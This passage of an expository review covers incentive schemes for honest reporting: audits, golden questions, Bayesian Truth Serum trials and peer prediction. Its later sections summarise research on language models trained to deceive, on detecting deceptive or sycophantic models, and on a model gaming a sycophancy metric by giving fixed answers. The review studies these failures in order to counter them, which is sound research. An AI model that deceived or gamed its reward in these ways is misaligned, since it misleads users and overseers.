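With a cutoff of 0.5 and no fine, the rule audits 44% of people who claim 0.9 and 17% of those who claim 0.6. With a fine of 4, it audits 8% of those who claim 0.9. Meir and colleagues prove that, for a given maximum fine, no rule that meets their conditions can have both fewer audits and less overpayment. Applied to the distribution of American SAT scores, the rule needs no fines and audits 20% of students, with an average overpayment below 5% of the grade.

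All this assumes that an audit reveals the true score. A platform that checks five of a creator's posts gets only a rough estimate, so it could punish an honest creator for bad luck. Meir and colleagues handle noisy audits with more checks or larger fines, and they suspect that without fines no rule does better than randomly choosing between auditing everyone and paying everyone the maximum.

### Late checks, deposits and clawback

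In the running example, a bonus B of $12.50 lets the platform check only 1% of posts. But B is also the amount a reviewer can lose, and honest reviewers make mistakes. They lose B on 8% of checks, which is about one post in 1,250 when 1% of posts are checked. Xu and colleagues note that harsh penalties make a small number of checks effective, but that most real applications can't pay people less than zero. A deposit gets around this limit by taking the money before the reviewer starts. Clawback recovers money after payment, which works only if the platform can still reach it.

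If a verdict takes a year and reviewers value the delayed money at 45 cents on the dollar, as in the earlier example, qB must rise from 0.125 to 0.28. Most of that discount comes from the risk that a reviewer will leave and forfeit the money. The platform can remove this risk by settling accounts on schedule even for people who have left, which lowers the required qB to 0.14.

Creators can be harder to deter than reviewers because a falsehood may bring in extra revenue. Suppose an accurate post earns $100, a false version earns $112, and checks eventually catch one false post in ten. To offset the extra $12, the penalty for each false post caught must be more than $120, which exceeds the $112 the post earned. If the verdict takes a year, the penalty must be about $133, because a delayed loss deters less. The platform would have to hold back income from other posts or require a deposit from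 new accounts with no other income. A deposit that large would discourage throwaway pages, but it would also exclude honest newcomers who can't afford it and expose everyone to the fact-checker's mistakes.

### Hidden questions for the people who train AI

Developers who pay people to compare AI answers can mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know, instead of checking work afterwards. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. To find suitable questions, they ran a reward model over existing comparisons and kept those with the most confident predictions. In most of the six datasets they tried, more than 90% of the most confident tenth of predictions matched people's choices.

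An experiment with 90 annotators compared hidden golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who answered all the golden questions correctly were also more accurate on the rest of their work than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than the gap between those who passed and failed the attention checks. This is evidence that hidden questions identify careful workers, but not that they make anyone work harder. Because golden questions are chosen for their certainty, they also can't show who is good at the difficult cases, where a developer most needs human judgment.

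Liu, Cai and colleagues also show why a bonus for passing a test remains risky for workers even when the test is long. If effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. But workers who can see that they will pass comfortably do better by reducing their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where luck still affects whether they pass.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares expert checks with a cheaper method that tests whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This test can expose random clicking, but an annotator who always prefers the more confident answer would pass.

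### What peer reports are still good for

Once checks have made some reviewers reliable, the platform can use their answers to score others. Gao and colleagues describe a design by Luca de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above it. In the running example, a reviewer compared only with honest reviewers earns 8 cents a post for honest work and nothing for following an uninformative headline, so reading is worthwhile without further checks. The scheme requires everyone to know their layer, and an insider in a lower layer still earns more by hiding what only they know.

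Peer reports are also useful for finding false posts. With two honest reviewers per post, the running example gives:

| Findings | Share of posts | Share of these that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Both "supported" | 53% | 3% |
| One of each | 34% | 25% |
| Both "unsupported" | 13% | 75% |

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, 200 of them false, and can check 155. If it chooses all 155 at random, it finds about 31 of the false ones. If it instead checks 25 at random and uses the other 130 checks on posts that both reviewers marked "unsupported", it finds about 100.

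Only the 25 random checks should affect reviewers' pay. If the targeted checks did too, reviewers' pay would depend on which posts their peers flagged, and the answers that earn them the most could change, as they do when a platform pays only for claims that somebody happens to settle. With a $5 bonus, 25 random checks in 1,000 posts are just enough to make reading worthwhile, and the targeted checks are useful only if reviewers read the posts.

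## Trials with human reporters

The theorems assume that reviewers know how much each answer pays and choose the one that pays the most. But hardly anyone can calculate a BTS score, and most experimenters don't show participants the formula. They tell participants that an algorithm rewards honesty, then pay them by its scores. If answers improve, the cause may be the payment or the announcement. The difference matters to a platform because people who review posts every day will eventually learn which answers pay the most.

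### Announcing that honesty pays

A survey published in 2012 collected anonymous answers from 2,155 psychologists at major American universities about whether they had used any of ten questionable research practices. Every response earned a donation to charity. In one group, the size of the donation depended on how honest the answers were, as measured by BTS, and respondents received a link to Prelec's article. With this incentive, 22.5% admitted to ending data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% without it. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27.0% to 35.0%, and admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. Only the first two of these differences, and none for the other seven practices, were significant after a correction for testing ten practices.

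The survey treated more admissions as a sign of more honesty, since few people confess to shameful things they haven't done. The paper acknowledges that the survey couldn't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of asking for the truth.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, measured truthfulness more directly by asking people which names, products and scientific terms they recognised, without mentioning that a third were invented. In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. The researchers told the BTS group that a method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty and that the top-scoring third would earn $25 each. In the comparison group, a random third received $25. Some people in each group could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

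The second experiment had 117 students, and payment was calculated separately for each answer. A student in the BTS group earned 1.5 times the information score in dollars and, after each item, saw how much each of the two answers paid. The temptation was 25 cents for each item claimed.

| Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise | No BTS | No BTS, paid to claim | BTS | BTS, paid to claim |
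|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

BTS reduced false claims without making people deny much that they knew. In the first experiment, recognition of real items was 57% with BTS and 58% in the comparison group without temptation. The BTS participants also spent almost a minute longer on the questions. In the second experiment, students with both incentives averaged 35 cents an item, while one who claimed to recognise everything would have averaged 8 cents.

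However, the formula penalises false claims only when they are less common than participants predict, which isn't guaranteed. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people in the first experiment who had been tempted to exaggerate but had no BTS incentive. In that group, claiming to know an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and admitting ignorance scored 0.08. With BTS and no temptation, the scores were −0.99 and 0.34.

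Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times in private and paid a cent for each reported head. One group was also told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents. Tails made up 43% of the reports without this message and 47% with it. Assuming people lied only by reporting tails as heads, the message cut the share of misreported tails from 14% to 6%.

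The announcement is the most likely cause of this improvement. The formula can't explain it. BTS rewards honesty when people with different findings expect different answers from others, but one person's coin flip gives no information about anyone else's, so "heads" has the same expected score whichever way the coin lands. Participants in this experiment also didn't see any scores. Higher pay doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because when Frank and colleagues raised the comparison group's pay to match, people didn't become more honest.

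### Separating the announcement from the formula

In a second experiment, Frank and colleagues paid about 3,000 people a cent for every point they reported on five dice. One group received only the message about honesty, while another also saw the current score for each number as they chose which to report. The chi-squared statistic for how far the reports departed from what fair dice would produce was 387 without BTS, 148 with the message alone and 101 with the message and scores. Most of the improvement came with the message, and the gain from adding the scores wasn't significant for single rolls.

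Displaying scores beside the options also lets people choose the best-paid number whatever they rolled. A third experiment, which asked people to name their own price for completing a quiz, from ten cents to a dollar, has the same weakness. Fewer people demanded the full dollar under BTS, and when scores were visible a new cluster of answers appeared at 80 cents. Frank and colleagues see this cluster as a previously hidden group willing to accept less, but these people may just have been following the scores.

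Weaver and Prelec's experiment on donations provides further evidence that the announcement matters. They had 114 people vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Promising to reward honest answers to the hypothetical question brought support down to 47%, close to the binding result. Yet in that group the formula gave votes in favour an average score of 0.35 and votes against −0.10, so the promise had moved people away from the answer that turned out to pay more.

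Payment can also work without any announcement. Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the recognition questions, told them only that their pay would depend on their own and earlier participants' answers, and showed them their earnings after each item. Claims to recognise invented items became less common as the survey went on. In the last quarter, they were significantly rarer than in the second experiment's comparison group and about as rare as in its BTS group. But the payments were based on fixed scores from that BTS group, whose members had mostly been honest. The 27 participants could learn what each answer paid but couldn't change it, so they had no opportunity to coordinate.

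Moral appeals without financial incentives for honesty seem weaker. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 70 people could earn 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid by BTS. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 ways to motivate crowd workers, including BTS, and likewise concluded that financial incentives work better than motivational appeals.

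Two later studies cast doubt on the effect of BTS itself. Both were registered reports, for which reviewers approve the design and analysis before the researchers collect any data. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate Schoenegger's earlier finding that BTS changed people's answers to philosophical questions. They planned to recruit 700 British participants and divide them into four groups:

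- ordinary pay
- BTS
- ordinary pay plus a one-in-three chance of a bonus as large as the one BTS offered
- ordinary pay, with the task of predicting other people's answers alongside each question

Answers under BTS didn't differ significantly from answers under ordinary pay, though the study was too small to rule out slight effects. There was weak evidence that making predictions changes people's own answers. Few people have any reason to lie about the topics covered, such as determinism and the nature of truth, so the result is better evidence about whether BTS makes people careful than about whether it stops them from lying.

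In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) tested BTS on questions that people have a reason to answer dishonestly. They asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. Everyone earned £1, and under BTS the top-scoring half in each of two parts earned another 50 pence. To build trust in the scheme, one BTS group received the first bonus before starting the second part. Neville and Williams expected agreement with the statements to increase under BTS, but BTS reduced it, and the early payment made no significant difference.

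They conclude that BTS is unlikely to be a reliable remedy for answers that people give to look good. People who know that an algorithm is judging them may present themselves more favourably. But lower agreement could also mean that people were answering more carefully. Suppose 10% of people truly agree with a statement and 20% of respondents click "agree" or "disagree" at random. Then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% appear to agree, and an incentive that makes everyone careful lowers that figure to 10%. The 2012 survey has the same problem, since we can't tell from a change in the number of admissions alone whether answers became more honest.

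In the experiments on invented items, coins, and dice, everyone who was tempted to lie was tempted in the same direction. Frank and colleagues point out that BTS might perform differently among people with opposing interests, such as Republicans and Democrats answering a divisive question. Reviewers of political posts usually have opposing interests of this kind.

### Showing people the payments

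In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) instead showed people the payments and told them they could claim whatever they liked. In their game, a group of children visits one of two houses on Halloween without knowing which. One house gives out M&Ms 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child privately receives one sweet. A clown who can't check the answers then asks each child what it was and pays them according to the group's claims.

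Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played after passing a quiz on the rules. In the peer-prediction versions, they stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each received a dollar plus their average payment per round.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games in which everyone settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
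|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&Ms pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&Ms, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&Ms | About 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Breaking a unanimous answer pays more than joining it | $0.90 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium | None |
| Unanimous answers pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&Ms | None |

When M&Ms paid more, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&Ms rose from 8% to 46%. Gao, Mao and colleagues hoped that equal prices would make it harder for players to settle on one answer, but many groups settled on gummy bears. Some players explained afterwards that they had noticed gummy bears were more common, although their actual share was only 55%. In the running example, 70% of findings are "supported", so reviewers would have an even clearer hint about which answer to choose.

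The last two payment rules followed Jurca and Faltings's ideas for deterring collusion. They kept groups from settling on one answer, but no group settled on honesty, so removing a bad equilibrium evidently isn't enough to lead people to the good one. When unanimous answers paid little, players still averaged 57 cents, more than the 50 they could expect from honesty. By the end, about a quarter of them always claimed M&Ms.

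In a fifth version, each player earned a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of these players were honest throughout the game, compared with 15% to 20% under three of the peer-prediction rules. The flat-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so payment wasn't the only difference.

Kong and colleagues object that the experimenters never encouraged honesty, and that it takes almost no effort to report which sweet one received. The second objection makes the success of flat pay less impressive, since reading a post does take work. Gao, Mao and colleagues themselves suggest that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes much more effort than strategic answers. But when reading takes effort, reporters also have more reason to agree on an answer without looking.

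The BTS experiments and the Halloween game differ in both instructions and payments, so comparing them can't show which matters more. A better trial would vary the two separately and give people something to gain from lying. On a platform, reviewers who work every day and can compare earnings will come to resemble the players in the Halloween game. The 27 people who received no explanation also learned from their payments, but they learned to be honest because earlier participants' honest answers had determined those payments.

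### When reports decide who gets money

Roth and Rigol (2016, *Paying for the Truth*) tested peer prediction with reporters who cared who benefited. They asked farmers in India about their neighbours and told them that the reports would determine cash prizes. Farmers who weren't paid for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends. Paying for accuracy improved the reports, and peer prediction worked about as well as a payment rule based on checking the reports afterwards.

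Roth and Rigol also found, with some added assumptions, that honesty maximised a farmer's expected reward under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, given what farmers actually believed about others' answers. Of these trials, this one most closely resembles creators reviewing each other's work for a share of the same money. It is encouraging because the farmers had a real temptation to favour their friends. But farmers probably know a lot about their neighbours already, whereas someone reviewing a medical claim may need an hour to find out whether it is true.

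### Recognising careful work

A payment rule can reward honesty on average and still treat individual reviewers unfairly. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, students' total BTS scores correlated fairly well (0.69) with how well they distinguished real items from invented ones. Three students had very low totals and had claimed to know many invented items.

Scores for reviewing posts would distinguish careful people from lazy ones less clearly. Suppose Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule scores two reviewers in the running example by comparing their answers with those of honest peers. One reads every post, and the other always clicks "supported". The lazy reviewer scores higher than the careful one about 31% of the time after 20 posts, 18% after 100 and 3% after 500. A platform that removed reviewers with low scores after their first week would therefore lose many careful ones.

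In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several peer prediction mechanisms to three million grades that students on edX, an online course provider, had given each other's work. They examined how much the scores varied, how strongly they rewarded effort, and what would happen if students coordinated on signals that carried little information. Such a simulation can show what scores students would have received for the grades they gave, but not how they would have graded if the scores had affected how much they were paid.

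Chen and colleagues note that some earlier mechanisms strengthened the incentives for honesty but produced scores that reflected the quality of a person's work less well. Of the methods they tested in simulations, their own ranking method was the most sensitive to quality.

### Answers copied from a chatbot

Crowd workers can now ask a language model a question and click whatever answer it suggests. Programs that detect AI-written text don't help when the answer is a single click. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses peer prediction instead. The employer first gets language models' answers to the same questions, then measures how closely two workers' answers are related after accounting for the models' answers.

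Suppose two reviewers copy the same chatbot, which marks 70% of posts "supported". They always agree, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.42 a post, compared with 0.08 for honest reviewers. If the platform groups posts by the chatbot's answer, as it would by a headline's tone, the copiers score zero. Honest reviewers still score 0.065 if the chatbot is as accurate as they are and its mistakes are independent of theirs. A reviewer who starts from the chatbot's answer but corrects some of its errors can earn a positive score, because the corrections add information.

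The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data. The method is useful for cleaning up a dataset, but this result doesn't show whether workers would stop copying if the score determined their pay. The employer also needs answers similar to those the workers are copying, and these become harder to get as workers use more models.

Better chatbots also make honest reviewers harder to tell from copiers. If the chatbot in the example were right about 95% of both true and false claims, its answer would already contain most of what honest reviewers agree on. They would score only about 0.02, which would make them almost indistinguishable from copiers.

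## Peer-prediction rewards for language models

Peer prediction can also score language models' own answers. A model doesn't need to understand the reward rule, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to measure accuracy.

Most of the mechanisms described so far score a choice among a few options, but language models write paragraphs. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses language models to extend peer prediction to written reviews. Four later works use peer prediction to make models' own answers more truthful or accurate. None of them trains a model with more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

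### Predicting one written answer from another

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, several participant models answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, another is the target, and a separate expert model predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source earns the improvement:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

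Participants take turns in the two roles. A target earns nothing, but participants don't know which role they have, so they have a reason to be informative in both.

The system computes the log-probability of the target's whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities that the expert assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Beforehand, the system gives the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so it can learn how the two tend to differ. The answers contain both reasoning and conclusions, and the reasoning dominates the score because it is longer.

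The running example shows what this score pays when the answers are single clicks. An expert who knows the example's probabilities moves its forecast of "supported" from 70% to 75.7% or 56.7%, depending on the source's answer. With natural logarithms, the source earns:

| Source's answer | Target says "supported" | Target says "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| "Unsupported" | −0.21 | 0.37 |

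A reviewer who found "unsupported" has an expected reward of 0.04 for reporting it and −0.05 for lying. Honest reviewers receive an average reward of 0.0175 over all posts, which is the mutual information between two reviewers' findings. The method therefore gives the reward that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed, but a language model supplies the probabilities.

An insider who alone knows about a forged document would still do better by lying if limited to one click, but a written answer can convey more. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in a talk with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. They ask the audience how many times the small circle turns, and then what a random person in the room would answer. The correct answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who understands why it is four can also guess that many others will say three, whereas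 someone who believes it is three has no way to anticipate "four". A source that explains why three is tempting but wrong can therefore help the expert predict either answer, while a source that just writes "4" helps much less when the target answer is "3".

### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a common prior. Everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof again uses the data processing inequality.

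The theorem also assumes that the experts know how the participants are behaving. Suppose every reviewer in the running example says "supported" while the expert still assumes that they are honest. Each source then earns 0.08, more than four times the honest average. Under the theorem's assumption, the expert would know that every reviewer gives the same answer and would learn nothing from the source's, so the source would earn zero. In practice, the expert has only three examples from which to learn the pattern.

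In the theory, experts are also rewarded for accurate predictions. Their reward would be highest if all participants always gave the same answer, so their interests conflict with the designer's. This conflict didn't arise in the experiments because Qiu and colleagues never trained the experts.

The second theorem lets participants and experts hold different priors, provided that the priors come from one population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than a small amount ε by lying. The numbers of participants and of experts must each be at least

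16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + k/δ)

In this formula, I limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, L limits how far two estimates of the same answer can differ, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose I and L are both 1, which allows differences of up to a factor of about 2.7. Lying lowers the expected reward by about 0.08 in the running example, so let ε be 0.05, and let δ be 0.05 too. With two possible answers, the formula requires about 2,800 participants and 2,800 experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, which Qiu and colleagues give as an example, it requires more than three million of each. Their training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to its results.

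### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair the damage without using any correct answers. To produce the repair data, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from a pool of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and instructed one copy to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of the size. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

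This training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Letting a language model grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters and the peer-prediction expert had only 0.135 billion.

The setting favoured the method in two ways. Three of the four participants were honest, so agreement mostly indicated the truth. The damaged model had also known the correct answers before the researchers taught it to deceive. Training an undamaged Llama with the same reward hardly changed its accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the reward can undo learned lying, but no evidence that it teaches a model facts it didn't know.

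### Whether a weaker expert is better

In further tests without training, Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction detected deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was above 100. The trend held when the participants came from different model families. It also held when the deceiver was a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, so it doesn't depend on explicit instructions to lie.

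They explain the result with a juror who must predict what a defendant will say. A capable juror can work out the answer with little help from an informant, but a weaker juror depends on one. A truthful informant therefore helps the weaker juror more and a lying one does more damage, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores.

A score that detects deception does not necessarily identify correct answers. In another test, Qiu and colleagues had participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answer questions honestly, and measured how each score correlated with correctness.

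| Size of the expert or grader | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones on average. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why the correlation became negative. The best expert was also mid-sized rather than the smallest. A developer with a trusted 7-billion-parameter model would have done better to let it grade the answers directly.

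The evidence on deception is also mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, it did so 79% of the time. But the rate was 81% with a 7-billion-parameter expert and 1.5-billion-parameter participants, where the expert was the larger model. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, it was only 44%, worse than chance. A large gap in size may help, but it doesn't reliably predict success. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so choosing the expert still requires some ground truth.

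Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models have more similar priors in scientific subjects. Most claims in online posts resemble general knowledge more than algebra, so the method did worst on the questions most like those a platform faces.

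### When half of the models deceive

Honest participants outnumbered deceivers three to one in the training experiment. Qiu and colleagues also varied that ratio among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive. When two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher, so training on those scores would have taught the model to deceive.

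An expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better. It still favoured the honest copies when two of the four were deceptive, and its results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how each participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. With this small expert, honesty gave a participant a higher score on average than deception, even in a group with three deceivers. A single model would therefore have some incentive to leave a deceptive majority, although its score might still be lower than the deceivers'.

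Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only the case where one participant deceives alone. Models can deceive together without conspiring, because copies that learned a deceptive habit from the same training will all show it.

### A training group as a survey

Mytsyk and colleagues apply the Bayesian Truth Serum to many answers from one model, without separate participants and experts. They use group-based reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a question, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. They sample 64 responses per question and treat them as survey answers from 64 people. Each response contains an answer to a true-or-false question and a prediction of what percentage of the group will answer "true". Each question comes with a user's opinion, because the aim is to reduce sycophancy.

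Suppose the user wrongly insists that a claim is true, and 16 of the 64 responses agree. If every response predicted 35% for "true", the information scores are

"false": ln(0.75 / 0.65) = 0.14

"true": ln(0.25 / 0.35) = −0.34

and training makes agreement with the user rarer. If every response had instead predicted 15% for "true", agreeing would score ln(0.25 / 0.15) = 0.51 and disagreeing would score −0.13, so training would make the model more sycophantic. The reward works only if predictions keep up with how sycophantic the model actually is. The prediction score is supposed to ensure this.

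Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a response earns the highest reward when its prediction is honest, whatever its answer. They also prove that when the group is very large and predictions are honest, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, even if many other responses are sycophantic.

These results leave several things unproved:

- The second result is about an infinitely large group, and there is no guarantee that 64 responses are enough.
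- It is an average over questions, so on some questions sycophancy may pay more.
- A ranking of expected rewards doesn't establish that training will reduce sycophancy, as Mytsyk and colleagues say themselves.

Training can also get stuck. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, they all score zero, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

### Fewer changed answers, on some models

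The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, 100 of which were used for testing. Mytsyk and colleagues asked each test question with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Training with a reward that did not use the correct answers reduced the share of changed answers from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

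Four other models gave weaker results. The table shows changes in percentage points for flips, and changes in the number of turns for a separate experiment in which a user kept objecting over five turns.

| Model | Flips, ordinary prompt | Flips, prompt that also asks for a prediction | Turns before the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 | −18.5 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9.2 | −12.3 | +1.04 |
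| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.7 | −9.5 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | −3.5 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.62 |

None of the changes in flips for the last three models was statistically significant. Qwen3 had less room to improve because it started at only 10% under the ordinary prompt. Some of its gains under the second prompt came from better formatting, since it gave usable answers to only 67 of the 100 questions before training and to all 100 afterwards.

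The Phi-3 result needs particular caution because, late in training, the model began giving the same answer with and without the opinion, which brings flips to zero without making the model honest. Mytsyk and colleagues noticed this because the model's accuracy fell, and they used the correct answers to choose an earlier version by hand. The conversation results are more consistent across models, but two of the three kinds of conversation also reward a model that never varies its answer.

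### Which part of the reward does the work

When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score, SmolLM3-3B collapsed onto a single answer and its accuracy fell to about 50%. This fits the theory, because nothing else kept the predictions accurate.

The opposite test, rewarding only the predictions, still cut flips by 13.6 points, which is harder to explain because that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. Telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers earn rewards may by itself discourage agreement. Alternatively, responses that give the majority answer may also tend to predict the majority's size better, so rewarding good predictions would indirectly reward the majority answer. Either way, the information score, which the main theorem is about, seems to account for less of the improvement than the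 theory suggests.

Flips rose by 11.3 points under Robust BTS, which should suit this setting because its guarantee, unlike that of the original, doesn't require a very large group. A variant that always gives the group the same total reward left flips almost unchanged. The Peer Truth Serum, with a record built from the model's own past answers, cut flips by 15.0 points without requiring predictions. The guarantee for Robust BTS applies once everyone is honest, but training starts from a partly sycophantic group, so the outcome depends on which answers score above average in that group.

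Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward must be higher for rarer answers, as it is in BTS and the Peer Truth Serum. They add that Robust BTS may be noisier, since it scores each response using two others, while BTS uses all 64. The earlier example fits neither explanation well. When 25% of responses answer "true" and the prediction or record is 35%, all three mechanisms give "false" a higher average reward, so they push the model in the same direction. The Peer Truth Serum also compares each answer with a single peer's, and in this example it is at least as noisy as Robust BTS. Each mechanism had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

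### The price of doing without labels

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B with methods that use the correct answers. The most successful was ordinary fine-tuning on questions with invented user opinions, which taught the model to give the correct answer whatever the user thought. It reduced flips to 1% and took about one-eightieth as much computation as BTS. Most of the extra computation in BTS comes from generating 64 responses to every question.

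For questions like these, buying labels is clearly better, since 800 true-or-false facts are cheap to check. BTS would be worth using where labels are expensive or impossible to obtain. The experiment provides little evidence about such questions, because its test required knowing the answers. It does show that BTS did almost as well as a correctness reward, which cut flips by 18.0 points in the same training procedure.

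### Are 64 samples 64 reporters?

Peer prediction theory describes people who each get a private signal from observing the world. Sixty-four responses from one model are generated with the same weights and prompt, so it isn't obvious that any of them reflects a private signal.

Mytsyk and colleagues address this by changing what the signal is about. The unknown state is how often the model would give each answer if it ignored the user's opinion. Each response's signal is one random draw from that distribution. The model can't calculate the whole distribution within a single response, because it would have to average over everything it might have written. Random sampling makes the model's reasoning vary between responses, so one response's conclusion is evidence about the others' conclusions. Sharing weights even helps, because it gives all the responses the common prior that human reviewers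 often lack.

The answer is coherent, but it means the signals carry information about the model instead of the world. In the running example, 64 independent reviewers would settle almost any claim. But if a model calls a particular false claim "supported" 90% of the time, 64 samples from it will give a precise estimate of that tendency and no evidence that the claim is false. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error. The reward may still be enough for sycophancy, where the aim is to make the model give the answer it would have given without pressure.

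Calling the samples agents also assumes that each one holds beliefs about the others and tries to maximise its own score. To support this, Mytsyk and colleagues cite research in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to perform Bayesian inference, but those networks had been trained for that purpose. Feng, Yu and Chen point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that the usual guarantee of a truthful equilibrium assumes Bayesian agents. A model in training is at best still learning to behave like one.

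The predictions don't quite match the theory either. The prompt asks what percentage of people would answer "true", but the reward compares the prediction with the percentage of "true" answers among all 64 responses, including the predictor's own. Mytsyk and colleagues asked about people because a language model has no natural population of peers to name, and they haven't checked how well the two percentages agree.

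### Several models instead of one

Different models are more plausible as separate reporters. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant mechanism scores the judges in batches of eight questions. Over ten rounds, the system adjusts each judge's probabilities of saying "correct" or "incorrect" to raise that judge's score, without changing the underlying model. The majority verdict then decides which answer to accept.

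| Test | Best comparison method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are large for a method that needs no labels or retraining. On GPQA, the result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

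The theorem behind the method shows that a judge with a fixed opinion gets the highest reward by reporting it. It doesn't explain these gains, which came from judges changing their verdicts. On MMLU, the three judges started at 62.7%, 46.2% and 42.4% accuracy, and all ended between 68% and 70% after moving towards a shared view that was usually better than their original views.

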